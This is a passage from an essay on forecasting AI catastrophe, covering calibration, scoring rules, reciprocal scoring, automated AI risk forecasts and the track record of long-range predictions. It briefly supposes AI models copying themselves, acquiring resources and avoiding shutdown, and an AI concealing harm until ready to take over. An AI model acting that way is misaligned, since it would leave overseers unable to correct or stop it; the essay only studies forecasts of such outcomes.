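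The second test needs far fewer forecasts because it compares 99.9 percent with only one alternative, 99 percent. After 331 straight successes, the record favours 99.9 percent over 99 percent by 20 to 1, but it favours 99.9 over 99.8 percent by only about 1.4 to 1. Ruling out every error rate down to 0.1 percent takes about 2,700 more forecasts. The 20 to 1 must also be multiplied by the odds one gave 99.9 percent over 99 percent before the test. In experiments, people who claim this much confidence are usually far less accurate than they say, so those starting odds shouldn't be high.

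Severe overconfidence is much quicker to detect. Participants in Fischhoff's general-knowledge experiment were right 88 percent of the time when they gave odds of 1,000 to 1. Someone with that hit rate has less than a 5 percent chance of getting 24 such answers right in a row. A few dozen resolved forecasts can therefore show that a person isn't that overconfident, though they can't show that her 99.9 percent confidence is justified.

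All these counts hold only if the forecasts succeed or fail independently. When forecasts come in groups of related questions, statisticians divide the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of forecasts in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. For 3,000 forecasts in groups of 100 with a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 50.5, so the record is equivalent to about 59 independent forecasts. Even if all 38,000 forecasts that IARPA's volunteers made with certainty had come true, they might have counted for little more than 344 successes, one per question, which is barely enough for the easier test.

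### How scoring rules treat the extremes

A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that people get the best expected score by stating their true credence. One example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Another is the logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under both rules, a lower score is better.

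| Stated probability | Brier penalty if right | Brier penalty if wrong | Logarithmic penalty if right | Logarithmic penalty if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 99.99% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |

A Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so the penalty for a miss at 99.9 percent is barely larger than for a miss at 99 percent. Under the logarithmic rule, each added nine increases the penalty for a miss by 2.3 units, and someone who says 100 percent and is wrong gets an infinite penalty.

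If the true chance is 99 percent and the forecaster says 99.9, her Brier score is worse by 0.000081 on average, which is the square of the 0.009 gap. Saying 50.9 percent when the true chance is 50 would worsen it by the same amount, although that error would hardly matter to anyone and the first error understates the chance of failure tenfold. Under the logarithmic rule, by contrast, the average penalty is about 0.014 for the error near the top and 0.00016 for the one in the middle, almost 90 times less.

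Even so, the logarithmic rule can't make up for a short record. By saying 99.9 instead of 99 percent, the forecaster gains about 0.009 with each success and loses 2.3 with each miss, so exaggerating raises her score until her first miss. After 331 straight successes, she leads by 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. This lead is equivalent to the 20 to 1 ratio in the earlier test and takes the same number of forecasts to reach.

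Meteorologists face a similar problem when they forecast how much rain will fall, because the rare extremes do the most damage. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that a forecaster can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong about extremes. The paper proposes checking whether amounts above a high threshold occur as often as forecast, and whether those amounts, when they occur, are as large as forecast. In one of its examples, a forecaster passes the first check and fails the second. If she were forecasting rain, she would give extreme amounts the right probability on average but on the wrong days, so she would usually underestimate the size of an extreme when it came.

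Allen and colleagues also build on a 2019 result by Brehmer and Strokorb, who proved that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail. A forecast may be wrong only about the rarest outcomes, which affect the expected score so little that the penalty can be arbitrarily small. Allen and colleagues show that using several scoring rules together doesn't solve this. Their checks avoid the problem by counting only the extreme cases. This is practical for European rainfall because meteorologists have records of many downpours, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

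### Taleb and Tetlock on rare events

The same problem underlies a bitter dispute about superforecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research programme identified through the IARPA tournaments. In 2022 Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, and several co-authors called the programme a "masquerade". They accused it of estimating extreme risks with sports-like contests instead of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and rarest events. Their main concern is fat-tailed risks such as wars and pandemics, where one event can outweigh all the others combined.

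Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the tournaments never had that purpose. IARPA wanted better answers to questions that events would soon settle, and it had deliberately left out very likely and very unlikely events. But they conceded that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of selecting and training forecasters to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody had ever tested superforecasters on extreme risks. They also restated their critics' worry that small gains in forecasting next year's global temperature are useless if the forecasters miss a one-in-10,000 chance of a sudden three-degree jump.

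Tetlock and colleagues replied that precaution also needs probabilities. Taleb's group wants society to act early against systemic risks but admits that some claims of risk are frivolous. Someone has to separate these from the serious claims by judging how likely each one is, even if they never write down a number. Tetlock and colleagues illustrated the tradeoff with rough figures based on the skill shown in forecasting tournaments. To warn of half the events that will happen, superforecasters must also raise false alarms about 16 percent of those that won't. To warn of 99 percent, they must raise false alarms about 90 percent of those that won't, compared with 96 percent for ordinary forecasters.

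Tetlock and colleagues seem right that nobody can rank risks without estimating them. But their concession matters more for extreme confidence, because a superforecaster's good record on events with a 10 to 90 percent chance doesn't show that events she gives a 0.1 percent chance happen about 0.1 percent of the time. Superforecasters have mostly given low estimates of AI risk, so this limits how much their reputation can support near-certainty of safety. Almost nobody who is near-certain of doom has a forecasting tournament record.

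### A bet nobody can collect

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Carol each estimate the chance that AI will have killed everyone by 2100 if someone builds superintelligence before then. Ann says 99.9 percent, Ben 10 percent and Carol 0.1 percent. If someone does build it and people are still alive in 2100, Ann will have given that outcome a 0.1 percent chance, Ben 90 percent and Carol 99.9 percent. The outcome would favour Ben's forecast over Ann's by 900 to 1, but Carol's over Ben's by only 1.11 to 1. Survival could therefore discredit Ann's near-certainty of doom while giving almost no support to Carol's near-certainty of safety over Ben's less confident forecast.

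Extinction would favour Ben's forecast over Carol's by 100 to 1, but nobody would be alive to calculate this. Anyone who compares these forecasts with the outcome will live in a world where Ann was wrong. If humanity never builds superintelligence, all three forecasts lapse untested.

Betting markets don't help either. A contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone pays only when its owner is dead, so its price should be close to zero at any level of risk. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives pays in full in every future where its owner could spend the money. Apart from a discount for the long wait, it should sell for close to a dollar even if the danger is great.

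Disasters that leave survivors create a milder form of the same problem. If a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, there is a 36 percent chance that fifty years will pass without one. In each year without one, a forecaster who says 0.1 percent gets a better score than one who correctly says 2 percent.

Michael Dickens usually believes Metaculus forecasts, but in *Is It So Much to Ask* (2025) he says he couldn't find an equally reliable forecast of existential risk. Forecasters on one Metaculus question gave a 0.3 percent chance of human extinction before 2100. A series of questions on the same site implied a 12 percent chance that the population would fall by more than 95 percent, or about 4 percent under the site's other method of combining forecasts. Dickens quotes another forecaster, Linch, who said that people have no incentive to do well on such questions and that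 some have joked about entering low numbers because they won't be scored if everyone is dead. Linch also thought that one of his own comments had shifted the community's estimate by about 10 percent.

Dickens was also dissatisfied with the alternatives. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts tried to change each other's minds, but the two groups' estimates of the chance of extinction still differed by about a factor of ten. In a 2023 survey, AI experts gave a median chance of 5 percent that AI advances would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The median was 10 percent when the question specified that the cause was human inability to control AI, although adding that condition can't make the outcome more likely.

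A commenter, skmmcj, replied that the Metaculus forecasts need not conflict. By then the site gave a 35 percent chance of a global catastrophe and a 10 percent chance that such a catastrophe would reduce the population by 95 percent or more, which implies a 3.5 percent chance of a collapse that large. Its 0.5 percent figure for extinction is consistent with this if about one such collapse in seven kills everyone. Dickens had also suggested that people with very low estimates don't understand the problem of aligning AI. The forecaster Nuño Sempere answered that they may instead disagree with how others frame the problem. He added that people interested in existential risk are more likely to take part in these forecasts, which would tend to raise the estimates.

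Dickens trusts his own estimates more than any of these aggregates. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 50 percent, in a list of figures that he calls "poorly-thought-out, weakly-endorsed". His figure has no better track record than the ones he rejects. His complaint that the survey contradicts itself is stronger, because readers can check it without waiting until 2100. But consistency checks alone can't settle much, because a person can give a forecast of 99.9 percent or 0.01 percent without contradicting herself.

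### Paying people to predict each other

If forecasters can't be scored against the truth, researchers can score them against each other. In *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), Tetlock, the economist Ezra Karger and Pavel Atanasov recommended adding this kind of scoring to ordinary tournaments, which they thought poorly suited to events with extreme stakes and slow feedback. They favoured a method called reciprocal scoring.

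*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The organizer recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two separate teams and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. A forecaster who expects the other team to be honest, careful and about as well informed as she is should expect its median to be close to her own best estimate, so she submits that estimate. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the hoped-for result as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without consulting each other because each expects the rest to choose it. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, that answer is the most accurate one.

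Other answers can be stable too. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful work. In each case, nobody gains by changing her answer alone. If everyone knows that at least one of the three always works carefully, and that careful work leads to the same answer, only 500 million remains stable. Karger and colleagues also consider that a forecaster might leave out a fact the other team is unlikely to know. But if each of that team's 50 members has an independent 10 percent chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 percent.

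In June 2021 they tested the method on ten questions about things such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of that month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One competed for prizes based on actual outcomes, one competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and one could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure, the group that tried to match the panel was about as accurate as the group scored on outcomes, and both were more accurate than the lottery group. On a second measure, which also covered the ranges people gave, the group scored on outcomes did slightly better.

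This is good evidence that people work seriously under reciprocal scoring, but it is little evidence about extinction forecasts. The superforecasters on the panel were competing on actual outcomes, so people who tried to match them were aiming at something tied to the truth. On a question about 2100, neither team is scored on the outcome. The experiment's questions also all resolved within four weeks, and its most extreme probabilities were 5 and 95 percent. On extinction, someone who privately believes the risk is 30 percent, but expects the other team's median to be 1 percent, earns the most by writing 1 percent, so the scoring will reward both teams for repeating a mistake they share.

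Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards sincerity instead. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. People earn points if their answer is more common than the group predicted on average, and also if their predictions are accurate. Suppose 40 percent of a group say that AI will probably destroy humanity, but the average prediction was 25 percent. Each person who gave that answer earns the natural logarithm of 40/25, or 0.47 points. The other 60 percent each lose 0.22 points for their answer, because the average prediction for it was 75 percent.

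The method relies on people treating their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Those who hold a view will then usually expect it to be more common than the group predicts, so they score best by stating it honestly. Karger and colleagues cite research in which the method made people's answers in online surveys more honest. The method might therefore help show whether someone who announces 99.9 percent believes it or is speaking for effect. But a sincere answer can earn a high score and still be false, because the score depends only on how many people gave each answer and how many were expected to.

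*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that can pay forecasters even if nobody ever learns the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone else's payment depends on how much closer their forecast was to the final one than the forecast just before theirs, measured on the logarithmic scale. If a forecaster raises the market's probability of doom from 90 to 99 percent, she earns 0.09 units if the final forecast is 99.9 percent and loses 1.1 units if it is 50 percent.

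The final forecaster has seen everyone's contribution, and Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, her forecast is a good enough substitute for the truth to make honesty everyone's best strategy. People can't profit by all repeating the same number, because they earn nothing unless they change the forecast. But two people who both say 99.9 percent get a better logarithmic score against each other than two who both say 50 percent, so an early forecaster has a reason to push later ones towards either extreme. The early forecaster's influence fades only if enough people with independent information come after her, and the less each of them knows, the more of them it takes.

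The conditions are hard to meet for superintelligence. The proof assumes that everyone started from the same probabilities before receiving any private information, and that each person's information is independent of everyone else's once the true answer is fixed. Yampolskiy and LeCun don't seem to have started from the same probabilities. People who worry about AI have often read the same books and essays, and so have many people who don't worry, so a long line of forecasters may add much less independent information than the proof requires.

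An ordinary prediction market that pays out at its own closing price would be worse. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble, since nothing outside it gives the contracts any value. It discusses a 2019 study in which researchers ran a market on whether scientific results would replicate. The replications took far longer than planned, so the researchers paid traders according to the final prices, which correctly predicted 75 percent of the outcomes. But the traders had expected payouts based on the replication results when they made their predictions, so the study doesn't show that markets can work without outcomes.

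### Learning from smaller losses

Another option is to forecast disasters small enough that people would survive to count them. The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which Harford calls the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, does this alongside its forecasts of mass death. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced AIRO in September 2026 with four models: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model does its own web research every week and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four forecasts. AIRO counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills at least 10 percent of the world's population.

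| Period | AIRO: catastrophe caused by AI | Human experts: caused by AI | AIRO: catastrophe from any cause | Human experts: any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next 12 months | 0.01% | not given | 0.04% | not given |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | not given |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The AI figures are the launch forecasts of September 10, and the experts answered similar questions in May and June. AIRO's 6 percent for 2050 is slightly higher than the figure Harford reported, perhaps because the models update their forecasts each week. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent for Opus 5 to 7.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. That these forecasts are within a factor of five of each other is only weak evidence that they are accurate, since the models presumably learned from much of the same text and can search the same web.

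AIRO forecasts a 0.01 percent chance of a catastrophe in the next 12 months. People would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to establish from that record alone that the annual risk is below that level. Running the models every week doesn't shorten the wait, because the 52 forecasts cover almost the same 12 months and are far from independent.

People could check AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses much sooner. These cover the total harm from cyber incidents, human-caused epidemics and misaligned AI at several levels of severity, one of which is 100,000 deaths or 220 billion dollars in damage. Harford points out that we can observe such losses and may learn something from them about larger ones. Forecasters do well on these questions by being right about what happens, and none of the schemes based on agreement can guarantee that.

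It is difficult to estimate the chance of larger losses from the frequency of smaller ones. A catastrophe that kills 800 million people is 8,000 times as large as an incident that kills 100,000. Suppose the chance of exceeding a given death toll is inversely proportional to the toll raised to some power, a common pattern for disasters. The catastrophe is then about 90 times as rare as the smaller incident if the power is 0.5, and 8,000 times as rare if it is 1. Forecasters who assume the wrong power could therefore be right about how often the smaller incident happens and still be wrong about the larger one by a factor of about 90. Allen and colleagues' second check is meant to detect this kind of error. The pattern might also not hold at all, because an AI that planned to take over might cause no visible harm until it was ready.

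AIRO's models also forecast how the risk depends on AI progress. They first predict the top score any AI model will have reached on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, six months later. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own prediction, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The predicted score can be checked within six months, but that check won't test the assumed link between the score and the risk.

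Skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. The institute is now using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilizations, to study such forecasts. Researchers can replay a game from the same point as often as they like and change one thing at a time, so in principle they could collect the thousands of independent outcomes needed to test 99.9 percent confidence. Even a forecaster who did well on these tests might not understand superintelligence.

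Forecasters can also say in advance which near-term events would change their minds. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger describes a project that brought together 22 people to try this. Some put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25 percent and others at about 0.1 percent. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and narrow the gap between the two groups. They estimated that the best question they found would narrow it by only about one percentage point out of 25.

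One question was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. The sceptics gave this about a 1 percent chance. They said that if it happened, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent, which would leave them 99 percent confident of safety.

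## How accurate are forecasts made ten or more years ahead?

Many forecasts from the 1960s, 70s and 80s were for dates that have now passed, and their accuracy might show how much confidence a forecast for 2100 deserves. Luke Muehlhauser looked into this for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that makes long-range forecasts about its own work. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reports that he learned little of value, mostly because people had seldom stated their forecasts in a form that anyone could score.

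### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Vague wording is the most obvious obstacle to judging long-range forecasts. In 1964 forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. The same year, they predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The early internet qualifies if wide access means thousands of users, but if it means billions, the forecast was more than a decade too early.

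Other forecasters gave exact figures. One predicted in 1980 that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000, and another predicted in 1972 that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by the same year. The actual figures were about 6.1 billion and 370 parts per million, so both forecasts were within about 4 percent. But the air already held about 327 parts per million in 1972, so the carbon dioxide forecast overestimated the rise by about a quarter. Muehlhauser points out that nobody can tell how hard a forecast was without a baseline, such as an extension of the existing trend, and old studies rarely allow that comparison.

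The worst gap for anyone interested in extreme confidence is the lack of probabilities, because nobody can check calibration without them. In the exercises Muehlhauser examined, people mostly gave no indication of confidence or used words like "possibly". They also had little reason to care about being right. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known studies ever went back to check the forecasts.

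### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years later

Philip Tetlock once wrote that nobody had shown an ability to predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond "the excruciatingly obvious" and some lucky hits. He had already collected forecasts that could test this claim. In 1988 and 1997 he had asked people for probabilities over 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last forecasts came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the results.

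Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Four of the 1988 forecasters and 11 of the 1997 group counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group counted as specialists in border disputes.

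The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance of being right. Three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Change occurred within 25 years on 12 percent of the proliferation questions and 23 percent of the border questions.

The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better). The "no change" columns show how someone would have scored by giving every change a probability of zero.

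| Years ahead | Proliferation: specialists | Proliferation: others | Proliferation: "no change" | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Specialists forecast proliferation better than other forecasters did. Looking 25 years ahead, they gave an average probability of 72 percent to the changes that happened and 9 percent to those that didn't, compared with 52 and 13 percent for the others. On borders, specialists did no better than the others, and errors grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did on proliferation.

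*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, measures how well forecasters distinguished changes that happened from those that didn't. The score is the chance that a forecast for a change that happened was higher than one for a change that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Proliferation specialists' score barely fell, from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the score for forecasts about borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

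Even when the specialists were right, they were far from certain. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave India an average 75 percent chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, North Korea 72 percent and Pakistan 71 percent. They gave Iran 52 percent, and it did not declare itself one. Evidently, people can know a good deal about the world 25 years ahead and still be right to allow a one-in-four chance of being wrong.

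Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the study. The groups were small, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The researchers had picked questions that forecasters had a chance of answering well, and the period turned out to be calm. The specialists' advantage also depends heavily on three countries, so a different decision by Pakistan or Iran would have changed the scores.

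### What a forecast of zero meant

The study can't directly test forecasts of 0.1 percent, because participants had to answer in multiples of 10 percent, from 0 to 100. When some complained that this was too coarse for unlikely events, the researchers told them to write zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10 percent. A zero could therefore mean anything from "impossible" to "almost 5 percent", and 65 percent of all answers were zeros.

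The published scores put a rough upper limit on how often those zeros were wrong. For border forecasts, the part of the Brier score that measures calibration was about 0.002, which looks excellent. If 65 percent of the border forecasts were zeros, that score is consistent with up to about 5.5 percent of the zeros being wrong. The true rate may have been much lower. But even with that calibration score, someone who took each zero as 99.9 percent confidence that nothing would change could have been wrong 55 times as often as she expected.

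A cruder count covers all forecasts below 50 percent. The border specialists were wrong on 96 of 1,066 such forecasts, or 9 percent, and the proliferation specialists on 18 of 792, or about 2 percent. Expecting no change was therefore wrong about four times as often on borders as on proliferation. These errors don't show overconfidence, because many of the forecasts expressed real doubt.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists gave an average of 5 percent for the next ten years and 11 percent for the next 25, and the others gave 13 and 18 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had used one before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others. Tetlock and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the true risk in those years was 5 percent a year or a billion times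 smaller. At 5 percent a year, the chance of getting through 25 years without a nuclear attack is 28 percent, so the world may have been lucky.

### How yearly risks add up

Long-range forecasters have to turn a risk per year into a risk over decades, and many do this badly. If an event has the same independent probability *f* in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ. Tetlock and colleagues use the example of a 1 percent annual chance of nuclear war. The chance of avoiding war for a century is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6 percent, which leaves a 63.4 percent chance of war.

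When an event has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, people commonly make the mistake of adding the yearly risks, which gives 100 percent for the century, or averaging them, which gives 1 percent. The forecasters in the study mostly did better than either, but they tended to keep their later forecasts too close to their first. Someone who gives an event a 20 percent chance over five years should, if the risk is constant, give it 36 percent over ten years and 67 percent over 25. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10 percent or higher raised their later forecasts by less than this. Proliferation specialists came closest to the constant-risk formula. Expecting the risk to fall could justify smaller increases, but Tetlock and colleagues don't think that explains these forecasts.

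This mistake makes long-run safety look more certain than it is. Someone who is 99.9 percent confident that AI won't cause a catastrophe in any given year, and who expects that risk to stay the same, should be only about 90 percent confident that it won't cause one in a century. To be 99.9 percent confident of a safe century, she would have to put the average annual risk at about 1 in 100,000.

Compounding can also make catastrophe look more certain than it is, because the calculation uses the yearly risk as if it were known. Suppose a forecaster thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent. Compounding her average of 1 percent gives a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within a century, but her actual chance is 43 percent, because she thinks there is a 50 percent chance of no risk at all. A risk of 7 percent a year compounds to slightly more than 99.9 percent over a century.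 If she gives even a 10 percent chance that no such risk exists, her total can't exceed 90 percent over any number of years. A person who reaches 99.9 percent by compounding must therefore be at least 99.9 percent sure that the danger is real and will last.

### Grading the futurists

Predictions about new technology are a closer comparison than predictions about nuclear proliferation and borders. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Karnofsky had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that futurists are usually wrong. He picked these three because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

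*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes how Arb searched about a third of the three men's nonfiction, but none of their fiction, and graded hundreds of predictions about technology and its effects. The figures below cover predictions for 30 or more years ahead. Most had no clear date, so Arb usually filled in the average for the same author. The second column of percentages uses the same grades but counts every ambiguous case or near miss as a failure.

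| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out ambiguous cases | Share right, counting them as failures | Share right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Some of Asimov's correct predictions are impressive. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read from books. He also predicted, wrongly, that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein's correct predictions were less interesting, and some, such as the absence of time travel, were easy to get right.

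Karnofsky concludes that the three were perhaps mediocre, but not hopeless. He leaves near misses out of the calculation. A stricter judge could reach a different verdict by counting them as false, and perhaps by refusing credit for predictions so vague or safe that they could hardly fail. Both approaches are defensible because they answer different questions. Someone who bet on a prediction that came true five years late would have lost, but someone looking for early warnings could still learn a lot from it.

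Individual grades can also be disputed. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this wrong, and a reader of Karnofsky's article objected. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth 12 years later, but Arb's grade is defensible if Heinlein meant travel for ordinary passengers. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model regrade predictions from one of Asimov's articles. Of the ten that matched Arb's list, the model gave seven the same grade, and its grades were generally harsher.

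Other futurists did about as well or worse. Karnofsky cites two reviews of predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of his predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. For 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one, and graders called 52 percent of the predictions flatly false.

These hit rates don't measure calibration, because the writers gave no probabilities and Karnofsky didn't ask Arb to infer any. The closest thing to a calibration test concerns *The Year 2000*, a work of futurism by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Reviewers judged about 45 percent of its forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser interprets Kahn and Wiener as 90 to 95 percent confident in their forecasts and concludes that they were grossly overconfident.

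Karnofsky accepts that past futurists were overconfident, but he thinks this is a separate matter from whether they could make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. He seems correct on both points. If careful people can be right about half the time on surprising claims, a surprising claim about AI deserves serious attention. But that record doesn't justify being 99.9 percent sure that such a claim is true or that it is false.

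### Accuracy by distance on forecasting websites

Forecasting websites record probabilities, but their histories are short. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav analysed about 45,000 forecasts from Metaculus and about as many from PredictionBook, a similar site for hobbyists. These forecasts were made between one day and ten years ahead. niplav knew of no large collection of resolved forecasts made further ahead.

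On any one question, forecasts became more accurate as the resolution date approached. Across different questions, forecasts were slightly more accurate on those that stayed open longer, but the correlation was close to zero on both sites.

A good average score on long-range forecasts may reflect easy questions more than foresight. People ask different things about the next decade than about the next month, and many long-range questions may concern dramatic changes that seldom happen. If only 10 percent of such changes occur, a forecaster who always says 10 percent gets a Brier score of 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual questions. On questions where yes and no are equally likely, an equally ignorant forecaster can expect no better than 0.25.

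niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead people can see before their forecasts become no better than chance. Depending on the site and the method, the answer ranged from less than a day to about 10²¹ years, which is far longer than the universe has existed. Tetlock and colleagues attempted something similar by extending their error curves past 25 years. On the fitted curves, border forecasts become no better than a coin toss just after 50 years, while proliferation specialists still do much better than that after a century. These curves are more believable than 10²¹ years, but they assume that history will go on being about as orderly as it was between 1988 and 2022.

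### What makes a distant claim predictable

The political scientist Daniel Treisman, commenting on the 25-year study, proposed that the most important factor is "causal regularity", meaning how consistently the same causes produce the same result. Tetlock and colleagues find this persuasive. To build a nuclear bomb, a country needs certain technical means and a motive strong enough to accept sanctions or the threat of attack. A specialist can check those conditions one by one, but borders change for too many reasons for a checklist like that to work well.

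Population is regular for an even simpler reason. In 1980, everyone who would be over 20 in 2000 had already been born. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air over decades, so its level can't jump from one year to the next. Claims that rest on physical law are safer still. Heinlein's prediction that nobody would travel through time is one of the few in the collection for which 99.9 percent confidence would have been reasonable.

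Some claims about superintelligence have a little of this regularity. Companies need chips, electricity and buildings to train large AI systems, and these take time to produce, so it is easier to be confident about the next year than about the next fifty. Yampolskiy compares safe superintelligence to perpetual motion, which physicists rule out because it would violate the conservation of energy, a law they have tested in countless experiments. Nobody has tested a comparable law about controlling superintelligent machines, so the comparison doesn't put his forecast in the same class as Heinlein's about time travel, and confidence in it has to come from something else.

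Being nearly certain that superintelligence will be safe often resembles forecasting "no change", since humanity has survived every new technology so far. In the 25-year study, "no change" was a reasonable forecast for nuclear proliferation over five years, when 2 percent of the possible changes occurred, but 12 percent occurred over the full 25 years. These percentages don't carry over to superintelligence, because the study listed countries that were plausible candidates for change, and superintelligence has no comparable list of past cases. But they show how quickly a forecast of no change can become less reliable, even on a subject chosen because it changes slowly.

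*Futurism's Track Record* gives its author's impressions from tracking down many old predictions, without a systematic count. Futurists were fairly good at foreseeing what would become technically possible, but they were often too optimistic about how soon, and they showed little ability to foresee the long-term social consequences. Predicting whether humanity would survive superintelligence, unlike predicting whether anyone can build it, means foreseeing consequences. Soares is surer of the outcome than of the timing, so he is most confident about the kind of claim that futurists have handled badly. LeCun's earlier figure of less than 0.01 percent is also a claim about consequences.

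Extinction may be easier to predict than the social details that futurists got wrong, because it is a much coarser outcome. Tetlock and colleagues observe that structural engineers can't say exactly when a house will slide down a hill, but can estimate how the risk depends on the steepness of the slope, the type of soil and the severity of storms. Someone could similarly be unsure of every detail of an AI catastrophe and still have good grounds for thinking that one is likely. But engineers can compare houses that slid with houses that didn't, and forecasters of superintelligence have no such cases to compare.

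## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 computers would pass his test 30 percent of the time. (In the test, a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.) People have made forecasts about AI ever since, and the predicted dates for many of them have now passed. Nearly all of these forecasts concern how fast AI would improve, not whether superintelligence would destroy humanity. But people's confidence about the second question often depends partly on how fast they expect AI to improve.

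### Dates for human-level AI

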